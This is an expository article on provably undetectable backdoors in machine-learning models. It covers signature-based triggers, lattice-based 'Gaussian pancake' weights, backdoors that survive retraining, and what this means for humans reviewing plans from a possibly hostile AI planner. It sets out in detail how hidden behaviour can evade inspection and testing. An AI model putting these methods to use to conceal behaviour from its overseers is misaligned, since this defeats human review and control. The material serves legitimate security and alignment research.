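# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors, program obfuscation and the review of plans from an untrusted planner

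## What does it mean for hidden behaviour to be provably undetectable?

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes an artifact, such as a computer program or a machine-learning model, misbehave on chosen inputs and behave normally on the rest. The input or circumstance that activates it is called the trigger. For years, some researchers would publish a way to plant a backdoor, others would publish a way to detect it, and the first group would respond with a better method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) then proved, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that the trainer of certain models can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will reveal, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

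*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings for fraud. The model is right about 90% of random filings. But the vendor has built it so that every fraudulent filing has some small secret change, or trigger, that will get it through, perhaps "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". Finding the trigger requires a secret backdoor key, which only the vendor has. The vendor can now sell tax evasion as a service, and the results of the authority's accuracy tests will still look normal.

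A plan is also an artifact submitted for approval. A planner describes actions to take in the world, a reviewer reads the description and accepts or rejects it, and an executor carries out the accepted plan. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, built an approach to AI safety on keeping these roles apart. In his "open agency" model, generative AI models produce many competing plans, other systems criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen one step by step. Drexler stresses that these are roles rather than machines, so one very capable model could fill any of them. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency*, by Turan, Collins and colleagues, describes a related but more ambitious proposal, which would require extensive formal modelling to represent the world comprehensively.

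The separation is attractive because reviewers can inspect a plan but not an agent's private intentions. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But the separation relies heavily on the reviewer. If a hostile planner can hide harm in a plan the way a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model, careful reading may not be enough. Judging whether the comparison holds first requires an exact definition of "undetectable", which cryptography provides.

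### Hard to tell apart

Cryptographers measure computation against the security parameter n, which is roughly the length of the secret key. An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that it always halts within nᶜ steps for some constant c. In the cryptography course at MIT, the honest parties are limited to one fixed polynomial, while the adversary may use any polynomial. With undetectable backdoors, the reviewer is the party under attack but gets the adversary's larger limit. The reviewer may therefore use far more computation than the generator (the party that made the artifact) and still fail to detect the backdoor.

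A probability is negligible if, for every c, it eventually drops below 1/nᶜ as n grows and stays there. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n³ is not. In *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*, Garg (2026) compares 2⁻¹²⁸ with the chance of lightning striking the same person twice in a lifetime, which he puts at about 10⁻¹². 2⁻¹²⁸ is smaller by about twenty-six orders of magnitude. A polynomial number of attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has only a negligible chance of success overall.

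Now take two distributions of artifacts, P and Q. Give an algorithm A one sample Z and let it answer 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Q]|.

P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible advantage.

Two such distributions can still be very different. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string which no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Suppose the seed has n bits and the output 2n. Then G can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so it never produces most of them. Someone with unlimited time could tell the two distributions apart by running G on every seed and checking whether a given string appears among the outputs.

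Beneath all this lies the one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. Garg's picture is password hashing: a website computes the hash of a password in an instant, and a thief who steals the hash cannot work back to the password. The word "typical" carries weight, because a function that was hard to invert only on a few freak outputs would protect hardly anybody's password. (Worst-case complexity, the more familiar kind of hardness, promises no more than those few.)

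Cryptographers can build pseudorandom generators and digital signatures from any one-way function. In a signature scheme, a signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a verification key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature fits a message. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a new valid pair of message and signature, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choosing. Everyone can therefore recognise valid pairs but only the signer can produce new ones, which is nearly what a good trigger requires. One of the 2022 backdoors uses signatures in this way.

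Proofs that a task is hard are mostly conditional. They work by reduction, which means showing how to turn any algorithm for the task into an algorithm for another problem that is widely believed to be hard. For example, a machine that finds square roots modulo N can be used to factor N when N is the product of two odd primes. A typical square modulo N has four square roots: modulo 15, the number 4 has the roots 2, 7, 8 and 13. A tester secretly picks 2, squares it and gives the machine 4. The machine receives only the 4, so its answer can't depend on which root the tester picked. Over many trials with random starting points, it will therefore return an unrelated root, here 7 or 8, about half the time. If it returns 7, the difference 7 − 2 = 5 shares a factor with 15, and the tester has factored 15. Anyone who believes that factoring is hard must therefore believe that finding these roots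 is hard. Garg uses this step to show that an algorithm for another standard problem, named after Diffie and Hellman, would also factor large numbers.

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable shows that anyone who could detect it could also break a particular cryptosystem. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the cryptosystem is secure. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Particular schemes are also sometimes broken or weakened. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), from the same month, states that neural networks had compromised no standardised piece of cryptography and that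 nobody expected them to. Since then, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US government's post-quantum standards.

If a cryptographic assumption is broken, the effect on a theorem about backdoors depends on whether the theorem relies on that assumption. A construction that works with any signature scheme survives the loss of one, because the hostile generator can use another. But if a construction depends on one family of mathematical problems being hard, it loses its guarantee of undetectability when those problems turn out to be easy to solve.

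Goldwasser and colleagues used these notions in 2022 to define "undetectable". The models that an honest training algorithm produces, over all its random choices, make up the clean distribution. A second, hostile algorithm produces a model together with a backdoor key. The backdoor is undetectable if the models from the two algorithms are computationally indistinguishable. Models with an undetectable backdoor therefore pass every efficient test that honest models pass, including tests of accuracy, because a test that separated them would be a distinguisher.

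It also follows that undetectability has meaning only as a relation between two ways of making models, not for a single model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out a practical problem with this: the 2022 proofs for full inspection need weights drawn from a known random distribution as the "null hypothesis", but a ready-made pre-trained model has fixed weights whose distribution nobody can write down.

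The definition varies with how much the reviewer can see. A reviewer with black-box access can only run the artifact on inputs and look at the outputs, while a reviewer with white-box access has the full description, down to every weight or line of code. Both terms describe the reviewer's access here, although much of the literature on attacks uses them for the attacker's. White-box undetectability is a much stronger claim than black-box undetectability.

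### Four tasks that go by the name of auditing

A reviewer who audits an artifact may be trying to tell whether it has been tampered with, or to find a trigger, which is an input that makes it misbehave. A more modest aim is to recognise a trigger when one arrives during use. The reviewer may instead aim for mitigation, which means making the artifact safe to use without deciding whether it contains a backdoor. A theorem that rules out one of these aims may not rule out the others.

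Detecting a backdoor, finding its trigger, recognising the trigger and making the program safe can differ in difficulty. Consider a program that does its ordinary job unless the hash of its input equals a value stored in the code, in which case it wipes the disk. The generator chose a long random input, hashed it and stored the result. A reviewer with the source code can see the clause immediately and reject the program, but cannot find the trigger without inverting the hash. The reviewer can easily recognise the trigger by hashing each input before running the program and comparing the result with the stored value. Making the program safe is easier still, because the reviewer can delete the clause. A reviewer who can only run the program will notice nothing until they happen to enter the trigger, so for them detecting the backdoor is as hard as finding the trigger.

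A small change to the program leaves even a reviewer who reads the source code unsure whether it contains a working trigger. The program compares G(x) with a stored string s, where G is the pseudorandom generator from before, x is an n-bit input and s has 2n bits. If the program's author made s by running G on a secret seed, that seed is a live trigger. If s is truly random, then except with probability 2⁻ⁿ no input matches it, and the clause is dead code. A reviewer who could tell these two cases apart could also tell G's outputs from random strings, by writing the string in question into the program as s and applying the same test. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient reviewer can do this.

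That is a full proof of white-box undetectability, but it would not worry a sensible reviewer, who would reject both programs because honest programmers have no reason to write a clause that wipes the disk when G(x) = s. Matching the clean distribution helps a hostile generator only if honest generators actually produce that distribution. Much of the work in the serious constructions goes into ensuring that they do.

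Someone able to find a backdoor's trigger may still be unable to tell that the network was tampered with. In a construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, each network begins with a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The hostile trainer changes only how that matrix is generated, and so learns a secret vector z that barely changes the output when added to an input. No algorithm, however long it runs, can distinguish tampered networks from honest ones with an advantage above roughly √(m/n), which is small when the compression is strong (though not negligible in the technical sense). An unlimited search would find z, but this would be little evidence of tampering, because honest networks almost always have such vectors too. The difference is that the hostile trainer already knows one.

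*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a different game, in which the defender tries to recognise a trigger when it arrives. An attacker picks an original function, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker writes a second function that agrees with the original almost everywhere but differs on the trigger. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received. Unlike a reviewer at the time of approval, this defender has a particular input to examine, so the impossibility of detecting a backdoor by static inspection does not automatically carry over.

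The trigger has to be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ at a single point and call either one the original, and there would be no way to tell that the other had been tampered with. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion piece from the Alignment Research Center, calls detection "static" if it happens without any particular input and "dynamic" if it happens at the moment of use. A plan's trigger may be an event in the world, so dynamic detection requires someone who is watching when it happens and has the power to stop the executor.

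Mitigating a backdoor that nobody can detect sounds paradoxical. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it to hand-washing, an analogy they borrow from the cryptographer Or Zamir. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there were none. The researchers' methods run a suspect model only as a black box and assume nothing about whether it can be trusted. The guarantee holds only if the true answers, which depend on nature rather than the attacker, have a certain mathematical regularity.

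### What an existence proof establishes

The theorems about undetectable backdoors prove that artifacts containing them can exist. A single construction defeats every efficient reviewer, including detection tools not yet invented and a reviewer who has read the paper and lacks only the key. This is a far stronger result than showing that each known detector misses some artifact. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

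The proofs do not establish how common such artifacts are. In the debate over *Sleeper Agents*, an experimental paper on deceptive language models, a defender of the paper used the term "existence proof" in the same sense, telling a critic that the paper offered an existence proof that deception might be hard to remove and did not claim that it necessarily would be.

There are decent reasons to think that cryptographic backdoors don't arise by accident. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptography is nearly always designed deliberately, and that minor changes in an implementation can destroy its security. ARC thinks it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the construction in its own proof. However, ARC also notes that most trained networks are already largely opaque to the people who study them, and Bogdanov and colleagues found their hard problem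 inside a random compressing matrix, a standard machine learning component that was not added for cryptography. The hard problem can therefore arise by accident, but an honest trainer who uses that matrix does not hold the key, z, and is unlikely to get it by accident.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that an attacker who can only corrupt the training data never gets the cryptographic advantage. The known constructions of undetectable backdoors depend on the attacker choosing the function itself or the random numbers behind it. The proofs of undetectability also assume that the reviewer sees only the finished artifact, not how it was made. ARC points out that a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, which suggests that records of how an artifact was made could be more useful than further inspection of the artifact.

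If we assume the planner is hostile, we don't need to ask whether hidden behaviour could arise by accident. But a planner may not have the kind of control over a plan that a trainer has over a model's weights, and a tampered plan may stand out from those that honest planners write.

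## How can any model be given a trigger that nobody else can find?

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the threat with a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Like the tax authority's model, it passes its buyer's accuracy tests. But Snoogle can sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells each paying applicant which few bits of the application to change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, to get the loan approved.

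Formally, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. Backdoor is the hostile training algorithm from the definition of undetectability, and returns a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input within a fixed distance of x that gets the opposite answer. If the two possible answers are +1 and −1, then

h̃(Activate(x; bk)) = −h̃(x).

The key-holder can therefore turn any input into a trigger with a small change.

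Small changes to an input can also flip an honest classifier's answer, and the changed inputs are called adversarial examples. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) gives a geometric argument that these are hard to avoid. If inputs are d random bits and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them, changing on the order of √d bits is enough to turn almost any input into one that it gets wrong. A planted backdoor needs far fewer changes and works on every input, but only the key-holder can use it.

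### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that uses no cryptography. The trainer divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. A checksum routine counts the non-negative numbers in each group. If the parity of every count (odd or even) matches the corresponding bit, the input passes and the routine overrides the classifier. Any given input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of passing, but someone who knows the string can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. However, the string is stored in the network, so anyone who reads the weights can copy it. Someone who collects enough triggers can also work it out.

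A digital signature removes this weakness, because checking a signature requires only the public verification key. The trainer treats each input as three parts (w, y, σ), where w is most of the application, y is a single bit and σ is a block of n bits, long enough to hold a signature. If h is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

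The model contains the verification key, and Snoogle keeps the signing key as its backdoor key. To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to the answer it wants, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits and leaves w unchanged.

The input needs room for a signature. In experiments with images, *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) used one scheme with 512-bit signatures and another with signatures of about 19,000 bits, which were too long for the smaller pictures. The last digits of a loan amount could not hold even a 512-bit signature, so a real Snoogle would want applications that included something larger, such as a scanned document.

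The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that a reviewer with black-box access can't detect. The proof shows that a reviewer who could detect it could be used to forge signatures. Suppose a reviewer can tell h̃ from h by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the reviewer must submit one of those reasonably often. A forger could therefore build h̃ with someone else's verification key, let the reviewer query it, and use the key to check each input for a valid signature. The first input that passes would give the forger a valid signature without the signing key. This is impossible if the signature scheme is secure, so no such reviewer can exist.

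Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find such an input either. The weights reveal only the verification key, and a secure signature scheme stays secure even when everyone has that key.

Efficient testing therefore cannot certify that a model has no adversarial examples. Even if a training method guaranteed that a model had none, a hostile trainer could return a model in which every input has a trigger close to it, and no efficient set of queries would distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

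### How far testing gets

Suppose that one input in 2¹²⁸ is a trigger, and that a reviewer tests a trillion random inputs per second for a century. The reviewer would run about 3.2 × 10²¹ tests, or 2⁷¹, so the chance of hitting a trigger would be about 2⁷¹ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁷, roughly one in 10¹⁷. A million reviewers testing at the same rate would raise the chance to only about one in 10¹¹. A single reviewer would need around seven billion billion years to reach an even chance.

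But rarity protects a trigger only against guessing. The triggers of the checksum with n = 128 are just as rare, yet a reviewer who reads the weights can make one immediately. The signature scheme must also resist more informed attacks. The US standards agency NIST rates a scheme at S bits of security if breaking it should take roughly 2ˢ basic operations, so at 128 bits an informed attack should take about as much work as guessing.

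Building the check into a neural network raises a problem, because signature schemes work on bits but a network will process any real numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest treating the sign of each number as a bit. But Shamir points out in the talk *Deep Neural Cryptography* that networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, compute continuous functions, so they can't round every input to exactly 0 or 1.

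Shamir's example is a single ReLU unit that outputs 1 on one secret string of n bits and 0 on all the others. Finding the string takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries if the inputs must be bits, but only n if they can be real numbers. Each query sets every entry to 0.5 and then adds n to one of them. If the output is positive, that bit of the secret is 1, and if it is zero, the bit is 0. This method finds a 128-bit secret in 128 queries, although the same secret would have survived a century of testing with bit inputs.

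The paper behind the talk, by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), reports that the same kind of trick recovers the key every time from a straightforward network version of AES, a standard cipher. It also gives an efficient and provably secure way to build any cryptographic function into a ReLU network. Shamir explains that, for signatures, anyone who found a real-valued input that passed the protected check could turn it into an ordinary forgery. But the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) exploited this rounding to extract key material from the protected AES network in 128 queries. They blocked the attack with a small fix, but whether the whole construction is secure in finite precision remains open.

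Both attacks recover a cipher's secret key, which a signature check does not contain. They still show that the theorem about signatures does not automatically cover a network that performs the check in its own weights. A hostile trainer can avoid the problem by running the check as ordinary code beside the network.

### Why captured triggers don't help

Even if the bank catches some of Snoogle's customers and studies their applications, it can't make a new trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares two attackers who both have the model, one of whom can also request triggers based on any inputs. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that get different answers, and returning a trigger that Snoogle supplied doesn't count. The backdoor is non-replicable if seeing the supplied triggers gives at most a negligible advantage. Requiring that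 neither attacker can find such a pair would be too strict, because the honest classifier may have adversarial examples that anyone can find.

The proof that examples are useless shows how an attacker without them can use the method of an attacker who has them. The attacker without examples makes a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the model, runs the method on that model and signs whatever the method requires. The method can't forge a new signature, so any pair of inputs it finds must exploit an ordinary weakness of h, which the original model has too. The signature scheme must be strong enough that nobody can make even a second signature for a message that Snoogle has already signed. Otherwise, an attacker could turn one trigger into another by altering only its signature.

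A backdoor triggered by a single secret value lacks this protection. In the earlier example of a program that compares G(x) with a stored string, anyone who sees the secret seed once can use it again. For this reason, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) adds signatures to a backdoor of that type. Each signature covers the details of one application, so Snoogle's customers can't reuse a trigger for another person's application. Only Snoogle can make new triggers, and the bank can't use a captured trigger to predict the next one.

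### What a reader of the weights sees

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who opens the model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that white-box inspection easily finds it. A reviewer could reject the model or copy the check to flag triggers as they arrive, but could not produce a trigger, as with the disk-wiping program that stored a hash. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest overwriting the part of the input that would hold the signature, which disables the backdoor but may reduce accuracy if the classifier needs that part.

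Most people who review plans read them in full, so they are closer to this reviewer than to a bank that only measures accuracy.

Some signature schemes allow a check only four layers deep. Such a check would look more like part of an ordinary network, but Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that it would be undetectable. Their white-box constructions, which tamper with the random numbers used in training, are undetectable but lack non-replicability, because anyone who compares one trigger with its original input can find the key.

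A reviewer who never opens the model may still get a clue from how long it takes to answer. Ngo and colleagues ran a signature check as a separate block beside standard image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on pictures without a valid signature was 80.11% with or without the backdoor. With a valid signature, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 1.03%. But extracting and checking the longer signatures took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. The theorem leaves out running time because black-box undetectability is defined only in terms of the model's answers, so a model can meet the definition and still be suspiciously slow.

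Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic checks directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, instead of training the models on poisoned examples. According to Eggen and colleagues' summary of the result, no polynomial-time adversary can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights. This seriously limits red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour with many different prompts. However, Draguns and colleagues did not achieve full white-box undetectability, so inspecting the weights might still reveal tampering, though it would not yield a trigger.

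### Surviving further training

Most natural versions of the signature backdoor remain even if a bank tries to remove them by training the model further on its own data. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error, and then adjusts each weight to reduce it. The bank has no triggers to train on, so the signature check returns "invalid" on every example. Tiny changes to the check's weights don't alter that result, so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged while it adjusts the rest of the model.

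Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that anyone can rewrite any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The new network runs three copies of the old one and outputs the majority vote. Changing one weight inside a copy can change at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit adds up the three votes, each 0 or 1, and compares the total with a threshold of 3/2. Since the copies always agree, the total is 0 or 3, so a small shift in the threshold makes no difference. No small change to a single weight can therefore affect the output, which makes every derivative zero. The rewritten network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

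A hostile trainer might not want this much persistence, because if the bank trains the model for a day and none of the weights change, it will surely ask why. The theorem also covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs. Many trainers add a penalty for large weights, which has its own gradient and would shrink the weights whatever the outputs were. The separate block that Ngo and colleagues used avoids both problems because retraining the classifier never changes it, but it is easier to spot.

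Backdoors that can pass a full inspection of the weights are less certain to persist. Goldwasser and colleagues left the question of their persistence open in 2022, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which implements one of their white-box constructions, leaves it to future experiments.

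## How can a tampered model pass a full inspection of its weights?

A reviewer who opens a model can spot a signature check because honest models do not contain one. To pass a full inspection, a backdoored model needs the same parts as an honest model, with weights that honest training could have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues built such backdoors for two simple kinds of network. Their hostile trainer runs the honest algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

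### Turning every feature by half a turn

The first kind of network uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for a slower type of classifier. The network has a single hidden layer that computes m features of the input. Feature i has a list gᵢ of d random weights, one for each number in the input, and a random phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. The weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training never changes them. It only chooses the output weights wᵢ. The network's answer to an input x is

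h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and sgn keeps only the sign.

Each feature behaves like the hand of a clock. The inner product plus the phase gives the number of turns the hand has made, and the cosine depends only on where it stops. An extra whole turn changes nothing, while an extra half turn reverses the sign of the cosine. So the hostile trainer picks a secret key ω and draws every gᵢ in such a way that ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 7.5. If ⟨g, ω⟩ ≈ k + ½ for some whole number k, then adding the key to the input gives

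cos(2π(⟨g, x + ω⟩ + b)) ≈ cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

The whole number k differs from feature to feature, but every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum and the answer change sign too. Because this happens whatever output weights training produces, the backdoor also works with training methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

The inner products are not exact half-integers, which leaves a small error in each feature. These errors could change the sign of a sum that is almost zero, so the theorem assumes that valid inputs keep the sum a reasonable distance from zero. The key can also leave most of the input unchanged. For any constant c, the trainer can choose a key with about d^(1/c) non-zero entries and a length of 2d^(1/2c). If the input has a million numbers and c = 3, the key changes 100 of them and has length 20.

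The finished network applies the same formula to every input and contains no test for the key. A reviewer who reads it line by line will find nothing wrong, except possibly in the values of the random weights.

### Why the weights give nothing away

Those weights are Gaussian in every direction at right angles to the key. Along the direction of the key, they fall into thin, evenly spaced bands, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

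Anyone who knew the right direction would see the bands. With a key of length 20, the bands are 1/20 = 0.05 apart, while the weights spread over several units. But if a reviewer looked along a direction just three degrees from the key, the ordinary spread in the other directions would blur the bands into a smooth bell curve. A reviewer searching for the key therefore can't tell whether they are getting closer. Some earlier detectors looked for directions in which a model's data had unusual variance, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these methods can't find the bands either.

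The proof that no efficient method can find them uses a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is always a list of d standard Gaussian numbers. In one version of the problem, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other,

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

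Here s is a secret direction, γ is a scale of at least 2√d, e is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The solver must determine which version it has received.

The trainer turns these pairs into network weights by keeping each y whose z is close to ½ and discarding the rest. In the first version, z carried no information about y, so the surviving lists are still plain Gaussian. In the second, they are Gaussian pancakes with the key γs. To get a key that affects only a few inputs, the trainer does this for a small d, scatters the resulting weights over random positions in a larger list and fills the gaps with ordinary Gaussian numbers.

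A reviewer who could tell backdoored networks from honest ones would make it possible to solve CLWE. Someone with a batch of lists of unknown origin could use them as the weights gᵢ, run the rest of the honest training and show the reviewer the result. They would learn from the verdict whether the lists were pancakes. This works because the rest of the training is the same in both cases and doesn't need the key.

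Bruna and colleagues had already proved that anyone with an efficient solver for CLWE and a quantum computer could find unusually short vectors in any lattice. A lattice is the grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Cryptographers believe that finding short vectors is hard in the worst case, and if they are right, the backdoor is undetectable. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the same belief.

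The trainer can publish the random numbers without exposing the backdoor, because they are the weights that the reviewer could not distinguish from Gaussian ones. A client could demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but the backdoored model would still pass unless the proof also certified where the random numbers came from.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* shows that the construction needs no special cryptographic software. The researchers built it with two common Python libraries, using inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 features and a key that changed 10 of those numbers. Adding the key changed 87% of the model's answers, and more than 99.8% once they forced the inner products closer to half-integers. The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a model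 without the backdoor.

Six statistical comparisons of the weights and the answers found no significant difference between backdoored and honest models. This is much weaker evidence than the theorem, because the comparisons checked general properties, such as whether the weights followed a bell curve, and didn't search for bands in a hidden direction. The comparisons also found no difference between two honest models with independently drawn weights, so they may be insensitive. The researchers do not claim that CLWE is hard for a problem this small. They add that using the key may leave a trace, because the same offset would recur in the stored inputs.

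### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction backdoors a network that applies a ReLU unit to each inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ and answers "yes" if the average output is above a threshold. The hostile trainer draws the weights from a Gaussian distribution with a slightly larger variance, 1 + θ instead of 1, along a secret direction ν that involves only a few of the inputs. Adding a multiple of ν to an input makes the units respond more strongly and pushes the average over the threshold, so the backdoor can only turn a "no" into a "yes".

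Spotting the extra variance is a problem called sparse PCA (principal component analysis), which is at least as hard as the planted clique problem. That problem starts with a random network of n people, where each pair are friends with probability ½, and the task is to tell whether someone has secretly made a group of them all friends with one another. No efficient method is known if the group has far fewer than √n members. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one from lattices, because a reviewer's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows but need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

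The network is a toy example. For an input of length 1, its average output is about 0.40. With θ = 1, adding 2ν to the input, where ν is at right angles to it, raises the average to about 1.20 in the backdoored network but only 0.89 in an honest one. With a threshold of 1, the key therefore works only in the backdoored network. However, the average in an honest network depends almost entirely on the length of the input, so anyone could raise it to 1.20 by tripling the original input.

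### When unlimited computing power barely helps

A reviewer with unlimited time could detect the backdoors in both 2022 constructions, but not the one in the compressing-matrix construction of Bogdanov and colleagues. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the difference between honest and backdoored models by total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, however long it runs.

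Their networks must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix A of Gaussian random numbers that compresses n input numbers into m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers are "bi-Lipschitz", meaning that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness levels of pixels.

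The first constraint lets the trainer hide the backdoor. The trainer picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws every row of A from the Gaussian distribution on the condition that its inner product with z is tiny. Az is then almost zero, so A(x + z) is almost the same as Ax, and the later layers receive nearly identical numbers for the inputs x and x + z.

The other two constraints make it hard for everyone else to find two inputs with almost the same output. Since the later layers can't map distant points close together, any such pair must already be close after the first layer. If inputs could be any real numbers, finding one would be routine linear algebra, because a matrix that compresses always sends some non-zero vectors to zero. Restricting the inputs to whole numbers turns the search into a hard lattice problem.

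Although each row looks as if it came from a Gaussian distribution, the matrix as a whole is slightly biased. Honest matrices also have vectors like z, but a trainer who starts from z is more likely to end up with a matrix that has many of them, just as choosing a family by picking a child at random favours large families. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of these vectors varies little from matrix to matrix, so the bias is small. The total variation distance between the tampered and honest distributions is of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

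The advantage shrinks slowly as n/m grows. To bring it down to 0.01, n/m must be about 10,000, so a 12-megapixel colour photograph, which has 36 million numbers, would have to pass through a first layer with only 3,600 outputs. Even at an advantage of 0.01 per model, a reviewer who received around 10,000 independently made models from one vendor could combine the evidence and judge fairly confidently whether the vendor tampers with its models.

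The best known test needs little computing power. The reviewer squares every entry of the matrix and adds up the results. The expected total is mn for an honest matrix and lower by about m for a backdoored one, because each row of the backdoored matrix has almost no component along z. Random variation in the total is about √(2mn), which hides most of the difference, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the test still achieves an advantage of order √(m/n), which is close to the limit.

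They also trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 numbers to 256. For that layer √(m/n) is 0.57, which is a very weak guarantee, and they did not calculate the actual distance. Tampering would lower the sum of the squared weights by about 256, against a typical variation of about 634, so checking that sum alone would detect tampering with an advantage of roughly 0.16.

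The 2022 construction relies on the hardness of lattice problems to hide the tampering. In the 2026 construction, the tampering stays hidden even if those problems turn out to be easy. This construction assumes they are hard only to show that other people can't find vectors as good as z, so if someone learned to solve them, the trainer would lose the exclusive advantage.

### What is the key worth?

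A backdoor matters only if the key lets its holder do something that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues turn this into a number, which they call backdoor strength. In their setting, an attacker wants two different inputs with outputs as close together as possible. The strength is

(smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve) ÷ (largest gap between the outputs for x and x + z).

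The outsider has all the weights but not the key. A strength of 1,000 means the key-holder's pairs are at least 1,000 times closer than any the outsider can find. At a strength below one, the key gives no guaranteed advantage.

Under standard lattice assumptions, if the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the strength of the backdoor grows roughly as 2^(n/m) divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. With n = 40,000 and m = 1,000, 2^(n/m) is about 10¹² and √(nm) is about 6,300, so the strength is above 10⁸ before dividing by the distortion factor. The distance between honest and backdoored models is then of order 0.16. In the clothing network, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is 448, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

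Bogdanov and colleagues also tested larger strengths on single matrices that compressed 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30. The planted vector produced an output of length around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three simple search methods got no lower than 0.03. But these planted vectors were far better than the theorem allows for, and at that point the tampered matrices are no longer statistically close to untampered ones. The researchers think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to tell them apart, but they have not proved it.

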